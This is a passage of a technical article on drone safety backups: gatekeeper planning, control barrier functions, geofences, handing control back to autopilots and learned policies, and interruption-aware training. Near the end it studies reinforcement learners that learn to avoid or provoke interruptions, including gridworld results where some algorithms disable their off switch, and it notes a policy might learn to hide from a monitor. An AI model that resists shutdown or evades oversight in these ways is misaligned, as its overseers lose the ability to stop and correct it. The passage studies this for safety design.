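A fixed switching distance works for a wall straight ahead, but it is awkward for a drone that turns and maps its surroundings as it flies. The gatekeeper method, developed at the University of Michigan, checks whole flight plans instead (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022). It sits between the planner, which proposes a path, and the controller, which follows it.

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second and has mapped 30 metres of clear space ahead. Its planner proposes flying straight on for three seconds. Gatekeeper adds a backup path to the end of this plan, in which the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared and hovers. It then simulates the whole plan and compares it with the map. Three seconds of flight plus 10 metres of braking need 40 metres, so the plan fails. Switching to the backup after 2.5 seconds also fails, because it needs 35 metres.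 Switching after two seconds needs 30 metres, which fits, so the drone commits to flying for two seconds and then braking to a hover.

Half a second later, the drone has flown 5 metres and gatekeeper checks again. If the sensors have mapped another 5 metres, a fresh two-second plan passes and replaces the old one. The drone can fly the entire route this way without braking. If smoke blocks the view and the map stops growing, the longest plan that passes is the remainder of the old one, with 1.5 seconds left before braking.

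Suppose the planner proposes an immediate turn into an unmapped alley, and gatekeeper tests switching times of at least half a second. Every candidate fails, so until a new one passes, the drone follows its last committed plan, which ends in a safe hover.

The check covers only a few seconds of flight, but Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that the plan stays safe afterwards because it ends in a set of states where the backup can keep the drone indefinitely. In practice, a hovering drone can stay there only until its battery runs low, so it also needs somewhere to land.

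Hovering isn't always the right backup. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a drone following the edge of a wildfire. The flames could overtake a hovering drone, so the backup is to fly directly away from the fire, faster than it can spread.

### Control barrier functions

Gatekeeper leaves the planned path alone until it switches to the backup. A control barrier function can instead adjust the command a little at a time as the drone approaches a limit. Engineers choose a number, *h*, that is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit. Its simplest rule is:

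rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, so *h* is its distance from the wall minus 2. With *α* set to 0.5 per second, a drone 12 metres away has an *h* of 10 and may approach at up to 5 metres per second. At 4 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 2 metres the drone can't move any closer. The rule doesn't restrict movement away from the wall or along it.

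When the policy commands 3 metres per second towards the wall, the drone flies at that speed 12 metres away but has slowed to 1 metre per second by 4 metres. At each step, a small optimisation called a quadratic program finds the permitted command closest to the original. Someone flying by hand would notice the drone responding less to commands towards the wall, but would otherwise keep control.

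But a drone's motors limit how hard it can brake. Following the speed limit in this example requires braking at *α* times the approach speed. With *α* at 0.5 and a speed of 5 metres per second, the drone needs to brake at a comfortable 2.5 metres per second squared. With *α* at 2, it could approach at 20 metres per second from 12 metres away, but would then need to brake at 40 metres per second squared. A drone that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared would crash because it could not brake as hard as its software commanded.

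Backup control barrier functions avoid this by including a backup manoeuvre that the drone can physically carry out. The software predicts the path the drone would follow if the backup took over now, then applies the inequality along that whole path. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) explain that the backup can serve as a certificate that the drone can still reach safety, even if the drone never flies it.

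### When a backup is too cautious

A backup can also stop the drone when carrying on would be safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call the cause "safety evaluation on backup", meaning that the software checks whether the backup would be safe rather than whether the original plan would be.

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a corridor that is 10 metres away and 30 metres wide. A helicopter will fly through the corridor in eight seconds. The drone can be across in four seconds, but if it flies for another tenth of a second and then brakes, it will stop inside the corridor. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the backup, here braking, works after the next control step, so it makes the drone stop before it enters.

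Gatekeeper can look further ahead. If the drone flies for four seconds and then brakes, it stops 10 metres beyond the corridor, so the plan passes. But if gatekeeper looks only two seconds ahead, every plan ends inside the corridor and the drone has to wait. Looking further ahead reduces needless stops but relies more on the forecast of the helicopter's position.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the original command unchanged everywhere that model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in more places. They illustrate the differences in simulated scenarios, including two with moving obstacles. The proof compares methods that use the same backup and model, so it doesn't show which would cause fewer needless stops on a real drone with noisy sensors.

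### Heavy loads and limited thrust

Recent work tries to make these guarantees less dependent on an exact model of the aircraft. This matters for a delivery drone, whose weight and handling change when it picks up or drops a package.

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates unknown properties during flight and calculates a maximum error for each estimate. Suppose a drone carrying an unknown load can brake at somewhere between 4 and 5 metres per second squared. The software has to allow 12.5 metres for stopping from 10 metres per second, because the drone might need that much. If flight data later show that the drone can brake at 4.5 or more, the software can allow about 11.1 metres and let the drone fly closer to obstacles.

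The method covers uncertainty in how strongly the motors affect the aircraft and in how it moves without motor input. Daş and colleagues demonstrate it on a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The guarantee holds only if the true values lie within the range engineers set beforehand, and a broken propeller could easily put them outside that range.

van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, deal with a different source of caution. Standard methods use the same controller to bring the drone into a safe hover and to keep it there. A controller that is good at hovering may be slow to stop. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, for instance, a drone at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres, compared with 10 metres for a controller that brakes at 5. van Wijk and colleagues let a more forceful controller do the stopping and blend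 in the proven hover controller near the end. The drone can then use more of the available space without exceeding its motor limits.

Other work keeps the drone inside a "safe tube" around its planned path. *Flatness based Quadcopter Trajectory Planning and Tracking with Continuous time Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which the corrections also respect limits on thrust, roll and pitch. The tests include simulations and flights with a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadcopter.

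### From simulation to real drones

The best numbers for gatekeeper come from simulation. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) simulated one leader and two followers flying among 25 cylindrical obstacles. The leader followed a safe path computed in advance, and the followers' backup was to join that path with enough space between them.

The aircraft avoided collisions in all 100 trials with gatekeeper, compared with 68 for a method that repeatedly optimised the path a short way ahead and 22 for one based on control barrier functions. Gatekeeper's followers strayed 6.3 metres on average from their places in the formation, against 4.3 metres for the path optimiser, because they left formation more readily to stay safe.

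The results are impressive for the chosen task, but the simulation assumed that the aircraft shared their plans instantly and without errors. The control barrier method also didn't have the leader's path as a backup, so its poor result is little evidence of how newer versions with backups would perform.

Vielmetti and colleagues then had three real Crazyflies form a single line, fly through a narrow gate and spread out again. All five runs succeeded, but a system that fails one run in five would still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time. The team had computed the paths beforehand and used motion capture to track the drones, so the flights show that small drones can follow these paths, but they didn't test whether the drones can compute them safely in the air.

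Agrawal and colleagues' earlier work came closer to normal use. Their real quadrotor mapped an unfamiliar environment as it flew, while gatekeeper filtered a human pilot's commands to prevent collisions. Llanes and colleagues tested collision avoidance between two real quadrotors, but restricted each to a vertical plane. These experiments show that the methods can run with real aircraft, but they are too small and controlled to give a failure rate for outdoor flying.

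### Geofences and detect and avoid

The most familiar automatic backup is a geofence that triggers an action, such as returning or landing. It can be simple, but the drone needs room to react before it reaches the boundary. The fence is little use if the operator hasn't configured a sensible action, as happened on the flight that reached 734 feet.

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes a stricter system, NASA's Safeguard. This independent unit updates five times a second and continually predicts where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. If the predicted path crosses the fence, Safeguard issues a critical warning and, by default, terminates the flight.

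Without air resistance, a drone would take about 4.6 seconds to fall from 104 metres. At a horizontal speed of 10 metres per second, it would travel 46 metres sideways in that time, so Safeguard would have to act at least that far from the fence. A drone flying lower or slower could go closer.

On 16 March 2022, the NASA team flew a 1.6-kilometre route in a partly virtual city with Safeguard and software that assessed other risks. The team set the thresholds to trigger problems along the way, with results that included these:

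| Situation | Action selected |
|---|---|
| Simulated high wind with people below | Return or land at a prepared site |
| Similar wind, but a building would shelter people where the drone might fall | Continue |
| A building well inside the 50-foot (15-metre) limit | Hold position |
| Low motor-battery estimate, a nearby building and a fence violation | Land |

The software chose actions in flight but didn't send them to the autopilot, so the test couldn't show whether they would have worked. The battery estimate still needed calibration. The thresholds were artificial, but an operator who connected a noisy estimate like this to an automatic landing could lose a healthy drone.

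Ancel and colleagues found a design error when they ran 92 test cases on the ground, then corrected it and repeated the tests. The error is a good argument for keeping backups simple, because a system meant to catch mistakes can also contain them.

Detect-and-avoid systems protect against collisions with moving aircraft, which a geofence can't do. ACAS sXu is the small-drone member of a family of collision avoidance systems developed for the FAA. RTCA, an aviation standards body, published performance standards for it in 2022. Its designers calculated penalties for possible manoeuvres in advance and stored them in tables. In flight, the system estimates the position and movement of nearby aircraft and looks up a manoeuvre with a low expected penalty. Tabassum and Bai's map of waiting times uses a similar idea.

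Engineers often judge detect and avoid by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system ÷ chance without it

If 10 in 1,000 encounters would lead to a near collision without the system and 2 in 1,000 would with it, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio measures the change in risk across many encounters, so a system that lowers the overall risk can still cause an occasional near collision by turning the wrong way.

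ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* is a plan to refine these ratios and add guidance for teams whose members share a fleet. Such guidance would be useful because one helicopter can trigger avoidance manoeuvres in several drones at once, and the drones must also avoid each other.

### When the backup and the person disagree

A backup can override a human pilot as well as a learned policy. F3269 gives the example of a ground-avoidance system, based on those used in F-16 fighters and adapted for small drones. The pilot flies until a crash is imminent. The system then takes control and returns it once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. Here the standard treats the pilot as the unassured function. It notes that pilots are licensed, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or incapacitated.

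The case for letting the backup override a remote pilot is strongest in the last second or two before a collision. The pilot may be judging distance from far away or watching delayed video, and has no time to investigate. If the backup acts only when it has to, overriding it will usually cause a collision.

The best argument for letting the pilot overrule an automatic backup is that the backup can intervene when it is wrong. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the automatic system acted on false readings from a faulty sensor. A drone pilot who can see clear air ahead should be able to stop a backup from crashing the drone because of a broken distance sensor.

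A reasonable compromise is to let the backup override ordinary stick movements but give the pilot a separate control to disable it. An accidental push of the stick then can't defeat the protection, and the pilot can still turn the backup off if its sensors fail. The ground station also has to show that the backup is flying and why, or the pilot may mistake a correct intervention for a fault. The case for a fence that the pilot can't disable is stronger when it protects a crowd or an airport, because a mistaken override puts other people at risk.

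F3269 also lets a person be the backup. This can work when a pilot is watching one drone with both hands on the controls. It is much harder to justify for a supervisor of a large fleet, because the standard requires the backup's output to be available when the monitor selects it. A supervisor who spends half the time helping other drones can't meet that requirement when a problem is urgent.

Automatic backups can also conflict with each other. The fence may require a left turn just as detect and avoid requires a right turn. ASTM requires a priority scheme and suggests choosing the option with the lowest risk. NASA's test used a fixed priority order, with landing above returning and returning above holding position. A fixed order is easy to test, but it can lead to a bad choice. For a drone with a weak battery above a busy road, landing immediately may be worse than flying another hundred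 metres to a field.

### Where the protection runs out

Every safety guarantee depends on the model used to calculate it. In *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022), a safety supervisor monitors a quadrotor that follows a ground vehicle. The calculations assume that the vehicle accelerates or brakes at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. If it brakes harder, the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers can assume a wider range, but the drone then has to stay further back.

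Sensor faults are harder to handle because they can affect the controller and the monitor at once. For example, a monitor that used the search-and-rescue drone's wrong altitude reading might have detected no problem. F3269's input manager is meant to catch such errors by comparing measurements, such as checking whether a reported change in height matches the measured climb rate. A separate sensor helps only if the same fault doesn't affect both sensors.

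The backup may also depend on the component that failed. In NASA's design, the risk software selects an action such as landing, but the commercial autopilot has to carry it out. This works if a learned planner has chosen a bad route, but not if the autopilot has frozen. In that case, an independent way to cut the power may be the only option.

If a monitor intervenes too often, the supervisor may eventually start to dismiss its alarms. With 50 drones in the air and one false alarm per drone in every 100 hours of flight, the supervisor gets one every two hours on average. A monitor can also switch repeatedly between the learned policy and the backup when a drone flies close to the limit. The usual remedy is to use two distances, such as switching to the backup at 14 metres and returning control only at 20. Even then, the policy may be poorly prepared for the position in which it regains control.

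Sometimes there is no safe backup. A winged drone in a narrow street can't stop or turn around, and a multicopter with a dead motor may be unable to hover. Gatekeeper needs a valid plan before takeoff, and keeps the drone safe only while the assumptions behind its latest plan remain true. Operators can reduce the risk by choosing routes that always keep a landing place within reach. A parachute can help after a motor failure, but it needs enough height to open, and the wind then determines where the drone lands.

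## Giving control back to the autopilot

A supervisor who has steered a drone around a crane can usually return control to the autopilot with one switch. By then the drone has moved, and perhaps turned, since the autopilot last had control. The autopilot also resumes with information it stored before or during the interruption, some of which may now be wrong.

### Old waypoints and a new position

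After a handback, ArduPilot, like PX4, normally sends the drone straight from its new position to the waypoint it was already heading for, possibly along a line nobody has checked for obstacles. Suppose a crane stands on the original route, 20 metres short of that waypoint. The supervisor takes over 40 metres before the crane, moves the drone 20 metres to the right and hands it back there because the way ahead looks clear. The drone turns towards the waypoint and passes about 6 metres from the crane. If she flies on until the drone is level with the crane before handing it back, it comes no closer than about 14 metres.

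The direct line is also a problem for surveys, because the drone misses part of the planned track or flies it on the wrong heading. ArduPilot's *Mission Rewind on Resume* describes an optional remedy. The operator sets a distance, and after an interruption the drone rejoins its track that far behind the point where it left. This gives it time to line up before it reaches new ground. For most vehicles, ArduPilot suggests twice the minimum turning radius, so an aeroplane with a 40-metre minimum radius would go back 80 metres. The software stores at most seven waypoints, so the drone may not go back far enough if they are very close together.

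When PX4 repeats the interrupted leg of a camera survey, it also restores the earlier speed and camera settings. PX4 version 2.0 adds an option that makes a multicopter rejoin its route without going back. This saves time on a delivery but leaves a gap in a survey, so PX4's guidance is to keep it off for camera work.

A drone may also restart its mission from the beginning. If someone uploads a new mission to PX4 during the pause, the drone begins at the first item. ArduPilot's aeroplane software has a setting that restarts the mission every time the pilot selects Auto mode. Both behaviours are reasonable, but a supervisor who has forgotten them will be surprised when the drone turns round.

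In a PX4 forum thread, *Abort waypoint navigation, then continue after manual, what happens*, a user describes an aircraft that switched from its mission to manual mode and back, then missed a turn. The team's safety pilot took over because nobody knew whether it would turn later. Another contributor replied that PX4 should have kept the old waypoint. The user then found that the pilot hadn't asked for the switch to manual. This is only one flight, but it shows why a supervisor needs to know what the drone will do next before handing back control, since otherwise they can't tell a late turn from a fault.

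### Errors that build up during manual flight

Even with the right waypoint, the software can start with the wrong command. A controller that reacts only to the present error may settle slightly downwind of its target in a steady wind. Many controllers therefore have an integral term, which grows for as long as the error lasts:

commanded velocity = *K* × error + *k* × accumulated error

This works well while the software is flying. But if the total keeps growing while a person flies, it includes errors the software could not correct, a problem engineers call integral windup.

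Suppose a pilot holds a drone 10 metres to the right of its route for 5 seconds, and *k* is 0.1 per second squared. The integral term becomes:

0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5 metres per second to the left

The pilot then puts the drone back exactly on the route and hands back control. The present error is zero, but if we ignore any error that built up on the way back, the software still commands 5 metres per second to the left. The total shrinks only once the drone has passed the route and the error has changed sign. With *K* at 1 per second, a drone that followed its commands perfectly would overshoot the route by about 4 metres within 3 seconds. It would not get back to within a metre of the route until about 17 seconds after handback.

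PX4's position controller has no integral term, so it wouldn't have this problem. But autopilots commonly use integral terms in their velocity and rotation controllers, where leftover accumulated error could make the drone tilt or turn unexpectedly.

The remedy is bumpless transfer. While the person flies, the software keeps adjusting its integral term so that its own command would match the person's:

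integral term = person's command − *K* × error

Suppose a pilot is flying at 2 metres per second towards a target 3 metres away. If *K* is 0.5 per second, the first part of the controller's command is 1.5 metres per second, so the software sets the integral term to 0.5 metres per second. The total is then 2 metres per second, so the drone's speed doesn't jump at handback. MathWorks, an engineering software company, includes this in its standard controller as a "tracking" mode for use during manual control.

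ArduPilot's developers discuss a similar method for take-off and landing in *Improving air-ground transition in position controlled modes*. They set the target position to the drone's current position and the desired velocity to its current velocity, so the controller has nothing to correct. After a handback, the software could then move the target gradually from there to the route.

Bumpless transfer removes the jolt but has no effect on the destination. A drone can accelerate very smoothly towards a crane.

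### Why a policy with memory is harder to hand back to

An engineer can reset an integral term because its meaning is clear, but a learned policy may carry forward dozens of unlabeled numbers. Conrad and colleagues studied what happens to such a policy when it regains control of their simulated drone.

Their policy is a recurrent neural network, which means that it keeps an internal memory and updates it at every step:

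new memory = *F*(old memory, latest observation)

Here *F* is the network's learned update rule. The simulated drone needs a memory because its information is patchy. It can track at most three of the ten other aircraft, and only within 8 metres, and the tracks are often out of date or missing. It receives the direction and distance of its destination for half a second, then goes without them for four seconds. During training, a policy without memory succeeded in only about 10 per cent of flights, even with just three other aircraft. The recurrent policy succeeded in more than 75 per cent of flights at each stage and went on to train with ten other aircraft.

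Normally, the policy's observations match its commands. For example, after it commands a left turn, it receives data from a drone turning left. During an interruption, it may still output a left turn while a supervisor steers right. Its commands no longer control the drone, but its memory keeps updating from the supervisor's flight. The observations include the drone's recent turns, but the standard policy has no input that identifies whether the policy or the supervisor commanded them.

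This can start a feedback loop after handback. The altered memory makes the drone turn slightly differently, which takes it to a different place, where its sensors pick up different traffic and the memory changes again. When Conrad and colleagues gave the interrupted and uninterrupted policies identical observations after handback, the difference between their memories faded. It faded much less in simulated flights where each drone followed its own path.

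### A model of interrupted control

The mathematics starts with a standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. It also assumes that the aircraft carries out whatever the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function:

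*P*(*a* | π, *s*) = probability that the aircraft executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π

Suppose a policy turns left with probability 0.5, flies straight with probability 0.3 and turns right with probability 0.2. Near a wall on the left, a backup forbids left turns and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1. The drone then flies straight with probability 0.6 and turns right with probability 0.4. Langlois and Everitt call the original probabilities the virtual policy and the ones that govern the aircraft the empirical policy.

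Conrad and colleagues replace the state *s* with the history of observations and actions, because the drone can't observe everything that matters. They use a function from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) that gives the probability that an interruption begins after a particular history. They add a second function that gives the probability that a particular supervisor hands back control after a certain number of steps. In one of their tests, a supervisor steps in when another aircraft comes within 2 metres. It hands back control when all other aircraft are more than 3 metres away, or after six seconds at most.

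### Matched flights

The team flew each simulated mission twice from the same starting conditions, with the same random seed for the traffic. The policy flew one flight without interruption, and a supervisor interrupted it in the other. In the main tests, the interruption began 10 or 14 seconds into the flight and lasted one or two seconds. The team ran 500 pairs of flights for each combination of settings.

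A "lost success" is a pair in which the uninterrupted drone reaches its destination and the interrupted one doesn't. The researchers excluded pairs with a collision during the interruption or in the first 1.5 seconds after it, so that they wouldn't blame the policy for a supervisor's bad flying. They defined five types of supervisor, all computer programs.

| Supervisor | How it steers | What it represents | Lost successes |
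|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | Follows simple rules with the same information as the policy | Onboard runtime assurance | 18–20% after one second, 23% after two |
| Simple oracular | Knows every aircraft's true motion and steers towards the goal while keeping its distance | A ground-based backup with network data | The lowest at both durations |
| Max-separation | Turns away from the nearest aircraft and ignores the goal | A cautious remote pilot | About 18% |
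| Antagonistic | Steers away from the goal and towards traffic, but avoids an immediate crash | An attacker | 25% after one second, 30% after two |
| Hold-heading | Flies straight on | A lost command link | 18–20% after one second, 23% after two |

The results also include a "potential-field" supervisor, at about 15 per cent, that isn't in the paper's list. The policy was trained with the first four types but not with hold-heading.

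These rates probably overstate the harm, because they count the flights that an interruption spoiled but not those it saved. In busy traffic, even a harmless detour changes which aircraft the drone meets later. If a policy succeeds in 75 per cent of its flights, and a detour completely reshuffles the outcomes without making them worse overall, about 19 per cent of pairs (0.75 × 0.25) would still succeed without the detour and fail with it. Another 19 per cent would fail without it and succeed with it. Complete reshuffling is an extreme assumption, but it may explain part of why flying straight for a single second seems so harmful. The differences between supervisors are more informative than the rates.

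One long interruption also did more harm than several short ones:

| Pattern | Total time interrupted | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four interruptions of half a second | 2 seconds | About 30% |
| Two of one second | 2 seconds | 37% |
| One of two seconds | 2 seconds | 48% |
| Three of one second | 3 seconds | About 35% |

The drone did better with three one-second interruptions than with a single two-second one, even though the supervisors flew it for longer in total. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the policy can partly restore its memory each time it flies. The 48 per cent is much higher than the rates for two-second interruptions in the first table, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

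### Separating memory from position

An interruption changes both a drone's position and its policy's memory, and either could cause a later failure. To separate the two, the researchers took the drone from the uninterrupted flight and replaced its policy's memory with the memory from the interrupted flight, leaving its position and current observation unchanged. Collisions after the handback point rose by 4.6 per cent. The measure again counts only new collisions, so the real harm may be smaller, but the drone's position can't be the cause because the transplant didn't change it.

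They also tested what information the memory contained. They fitted simple linear formulas that tried to recover facts about the flight, such as the distance to the nearest aircraft, from the numbers in the policy's memory. The score is:

score = 1 − (typical error)²

The error is measured in standard deviations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Before any interruption, the formulas recovered the distance to the nearest aircraft with a score of 0.72 and the policy's next command with a score of 0.91. They also recovered information from three seconds earlier, with scores between 0.55 and 0.64.

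Scores generally fell after an interruption, and they fell more for past events than for present ones. This makes sense because new observations can restore information about the present but not the past. In the quarter of flights with the smallest loss of information, 39 per cent were lost successes, compared with 54 per cent in the quarter with the largest. The link between information loss and lost successes remained after the researchers allowed for how far the interruption had moved the drone, its heading error and its distance from other aircraft. This fits the transplant result, although the policy may still hold information that a simple formula fails to find.

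The obvious remedies didn't work. Resetting the memory at handback made collisions more common because it also erased useful information. After a reset, the drone may have no information about its destination for up to four seconds, long enough to fly 6 metres across an area only 20 metres wide. Freezing or blanking out the observations during the interruption didn't reliably help either.

### Three ways to build in the interruption

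Conrad and colleagues instead gave the policy two extra inputs: the turn it proposed at the previous step, and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn and 0 otherwise. These let the policy distinguish its own manoeuvres from a supervisor's. The team compared three ways to use the inputs.

The dual-feature design processes flight information and interruption information separately, then joins them and feeds both into one memory. This is the simplest change, and training determines how the memory uses the interruption flag.

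The dual-memory design has one memory for the flight and another for the interruption, and combines them only to choose a turn. The interruption flag therefore can't disturb the flight memory, which tracks the traffic. But the flight memory still takes in observations from manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, without the flag to help interpret them.

In the gated design, the interruption inputs adjust each piece of flight information before it reaches the memory:

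adjusted feature = scale × feature + shift

The network learns the scales and shifts. A scale of 0.5 during an override, for example, would halve that feature's effect on the memory.

All three designs need practice with interruptions. The share of flights with an interruption rose steadily from zero to half during the first two million of five million training steps. The standard recurrent policy had the same training, so practice alone doesn't explain the new designs' advantage.

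Training on interrupted flights creates another difficulty. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes an action more likely if the result was better than predicted. Suppose the policy proposes a hard left, the supervisor turns right instead, and the drone narrowly avoids a collision. An ordinary update would give the credit to the left turn, which never happened. Conrad and colleagues prevent this with a mask:

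masked advantage = advantage × (1 if the policy was flying, 0 if a supervisor was)

The advantage is how much better the result was than predicted. The mask removes the credit for commands the drone didn't execute. The rest of the interrupted flight is still used for training, so the memory is trained across interruptions, and the part of the network that predicts future rewards learns from what the drone actually did.

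### How much the new designs helped

With scheduled interruptions, the new designs had a collision rate after handback of 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the standard recurrent policy, a reduction of up to 74 per cent. The rate of mission failures caused by interruptions fell from 0.23 to between 0.07 and 0.14, a reduction of up to 69 per cent. The new designs flew uninterrupted missions at least as well as the standard policy.

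A more realistic test uses a supervisor that steps in because of danger. When the supervisor became more likely to act as another aircraft approached, lost successes fell from about 0.47 to between 0.24 and 0.38, and the gated design did best. When the supervisor always acted at the 2-metre limit, the rate was about 0.24 for the dual-feature design and 0.29 for the gated design, but it stayed at about 0.47 for the dual-memory design, hardly better than the standard policy. A design that copes with interruptions at arbitrary times can therefore fail when they always come at the most dangerous moments.

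The team also asked one person to watch the simulated drone and step in once per flight, to prevent a collision or redirect the drone. Across 40 flights with each policy, lost successes fell from about 0.65 with the standard policy to between 0.21 and 0.25 with the others. The difference is large, but the operator chose when to step in, for how long and where to steer, so the interruptions weren't identical for the four policies.

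These results are a good reason to give a learned policy an interruption flag, which is easy to provide. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate for real drones. The simulated drone flies alone under the policy's control, in a flat plane, at a constant 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. The longest interruption in training lasted two seconds, whereas a detour around a crane could take a minute. Conrad and colleagues call for more training runs with different random seeds, three-dimensional flight, realistic delays and larger trials with people.

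The constant speed matters because a real multicopter could stop at handback. Hovering for five seconds would give the simulated policy at least one new observation of its destination. That might work better than any of the simple remedies, but it would need testing, because a policy that never hovered in training could respond badly to hovering.

### Learning to avoid interruptions, or to seek them

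Conrad's policies had finished training before the test flights. Older papers cover what happens when people interrupt software that is still learning. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it in. The robot may learn to stay inside and sort boxes, although its owners still prefer it to fetch them.

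They also work through a case with numbers. One option pays 1 at every step, but an overseer interrupts the second step at least half the time, and that step then pays nothing. The other option pays 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before it:

| Option | Total value |
|---|---|
| First option, never interrupted | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 |
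| First option, interrupted | At most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75 |
| Second option | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

Software that treats interruptions as part of the task will choose the second option. Similarly, a delivery drone that learns on the job might avoid a good route because supervisors often take over there. It could also learn to provoke takeovers if they tend to bring it closer to its destination.

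Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Whether that happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the best next action, and Sarsa uses the one that actually follows. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and the supervisor's choice is worth 4:

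Q-learning: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

Sarsa: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

Sarsa assigns lower values to situations that lead to a bad interruption, while Q-learning does not use the supervisor's choice in its update. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the supervisor's action.

Their proof requires the learner to keep trying every action, so the system must sometimes ignore the stop button, though less and less often as learning continues. That is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to accept in real flight, where no operator should want a drone that occasionally ignores a takeover command.

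In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues ask how to design agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". They say Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about a different one. Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation is wrong, because a version of Sarsa that samples its next action from the virtual policy is still on-policy but ignores interruptions as Q-learning does.

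The experiments tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which it moved erratically.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the virtual policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Yes | No |
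| Evolution strategies, which select policies by total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm both ignored interruptions and avoided damage to itself, because one that ignores interruptions also ignores damage that changes its actions. A drone with this kind of learning rule wouldn't resist a supervisor, but it might not learn to avoid a manoeuvre that wears out a motor. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes get both behaviours by treating the damage as part of the environment and only the supervisor's commands as modified actions.

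Safe handback is a different problem from safe interruptibility. A policy with no incentive to avoid interruptions can still fly badly after one because its memory is wrong, and a drone that recovers perfectly from every takeover could still learn to avoid them.

Conrad's mask doesn't settle the older question either. It removes the credit for turns during an interruption, but the turns leading up to it still get credit or blame for what the supervisor did. This did no harm in training because the interruptions came at random times, which the drone couldn't influence. If designers trained a policy with supervisors that respond to danger, it could learn to cause or prevent interruptions. Designers would want it to prevent them by keeping clear of traffic, not by hiding from the monitor.

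When drones in a fleet learn together, interrupting one can change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to that case.

### Checks for a handback

A handback procedure should cover the plan, the controllers and any learned policy. The first four checks below should be made at every handback where they apply, and the last three during the system's design and testing.

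| Check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Show the next waypoint and the straight path to it, and confirm that the path is clear | The drone cuts back towards the crane, or misses a turn and nobody knows why |
| Confirm whether the mission will continue, go back or restart | A survey has a gap, or a newly uploaded mission begins at its first item |
| Match the controller's targets and integral terms to the drone's current motion | A drone that is exactly on its route receives a command to fly sideways at 5 metres per second |
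| Keep watching the drone after handback, with the takeover control ready | A disturbed memory affects the flight for several seconds |
| Give a learned policy an interruption flag and preserve its memory | The standard policy collides more often after handback, and a memory reset makes this worse |
| Set a maximum interruption, based on tests, after which the policy can't simply resume | A single two-second interruption spoils more flights than four half-second ones |
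| Test with supervisors that respond to danger, and check the learning rule if the policy will keep learning in service | The dual-memory design barely helps at the 2-metre limit, and some algorithms learn to disable an off switch |

When an automatic backup returns control, there may be no one to confirm anything, so the drone has to run the first three checks itself and have a safe action to take if one fails. PX4 already does this for the plan. If a mission fails its checks, the drone holds its position and notifies the user.

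## Training a drone on human interventions

Each takeover also produces training data. When a supervisor steers a drone around a crane, the drone can record its sensor readings and the supervisor's commands. Engineers can then retrain the learned policy on the recording, hoping the drone will need less help next time. The results depend heavily on when the supervisor stepped in and how well they flew.

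### Why copying recorded flights fails

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns only from recordings of a pilot's own flights. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) explains why this often fails in a forest. A good pilot steers around trees early, so most of the recording shows straight flight with trees off to the side. When the policy makes a slightly bad turn, the drone ends up closer to a tree than the pilot ever was. It then needs a hard turn, but the recording has none for the policy to copy.

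Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 steps, and a flight lasts 300 steps, or 30 seconds at ten commands a second. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it gives 0.3 wrong commands per flight on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the drone somewhere unfamiliar and every later command is wrong too. The average is then up to:

error rate × steps² ÷ 2 = 0.001 × 300² ÷ 2 = 45 wrong commands

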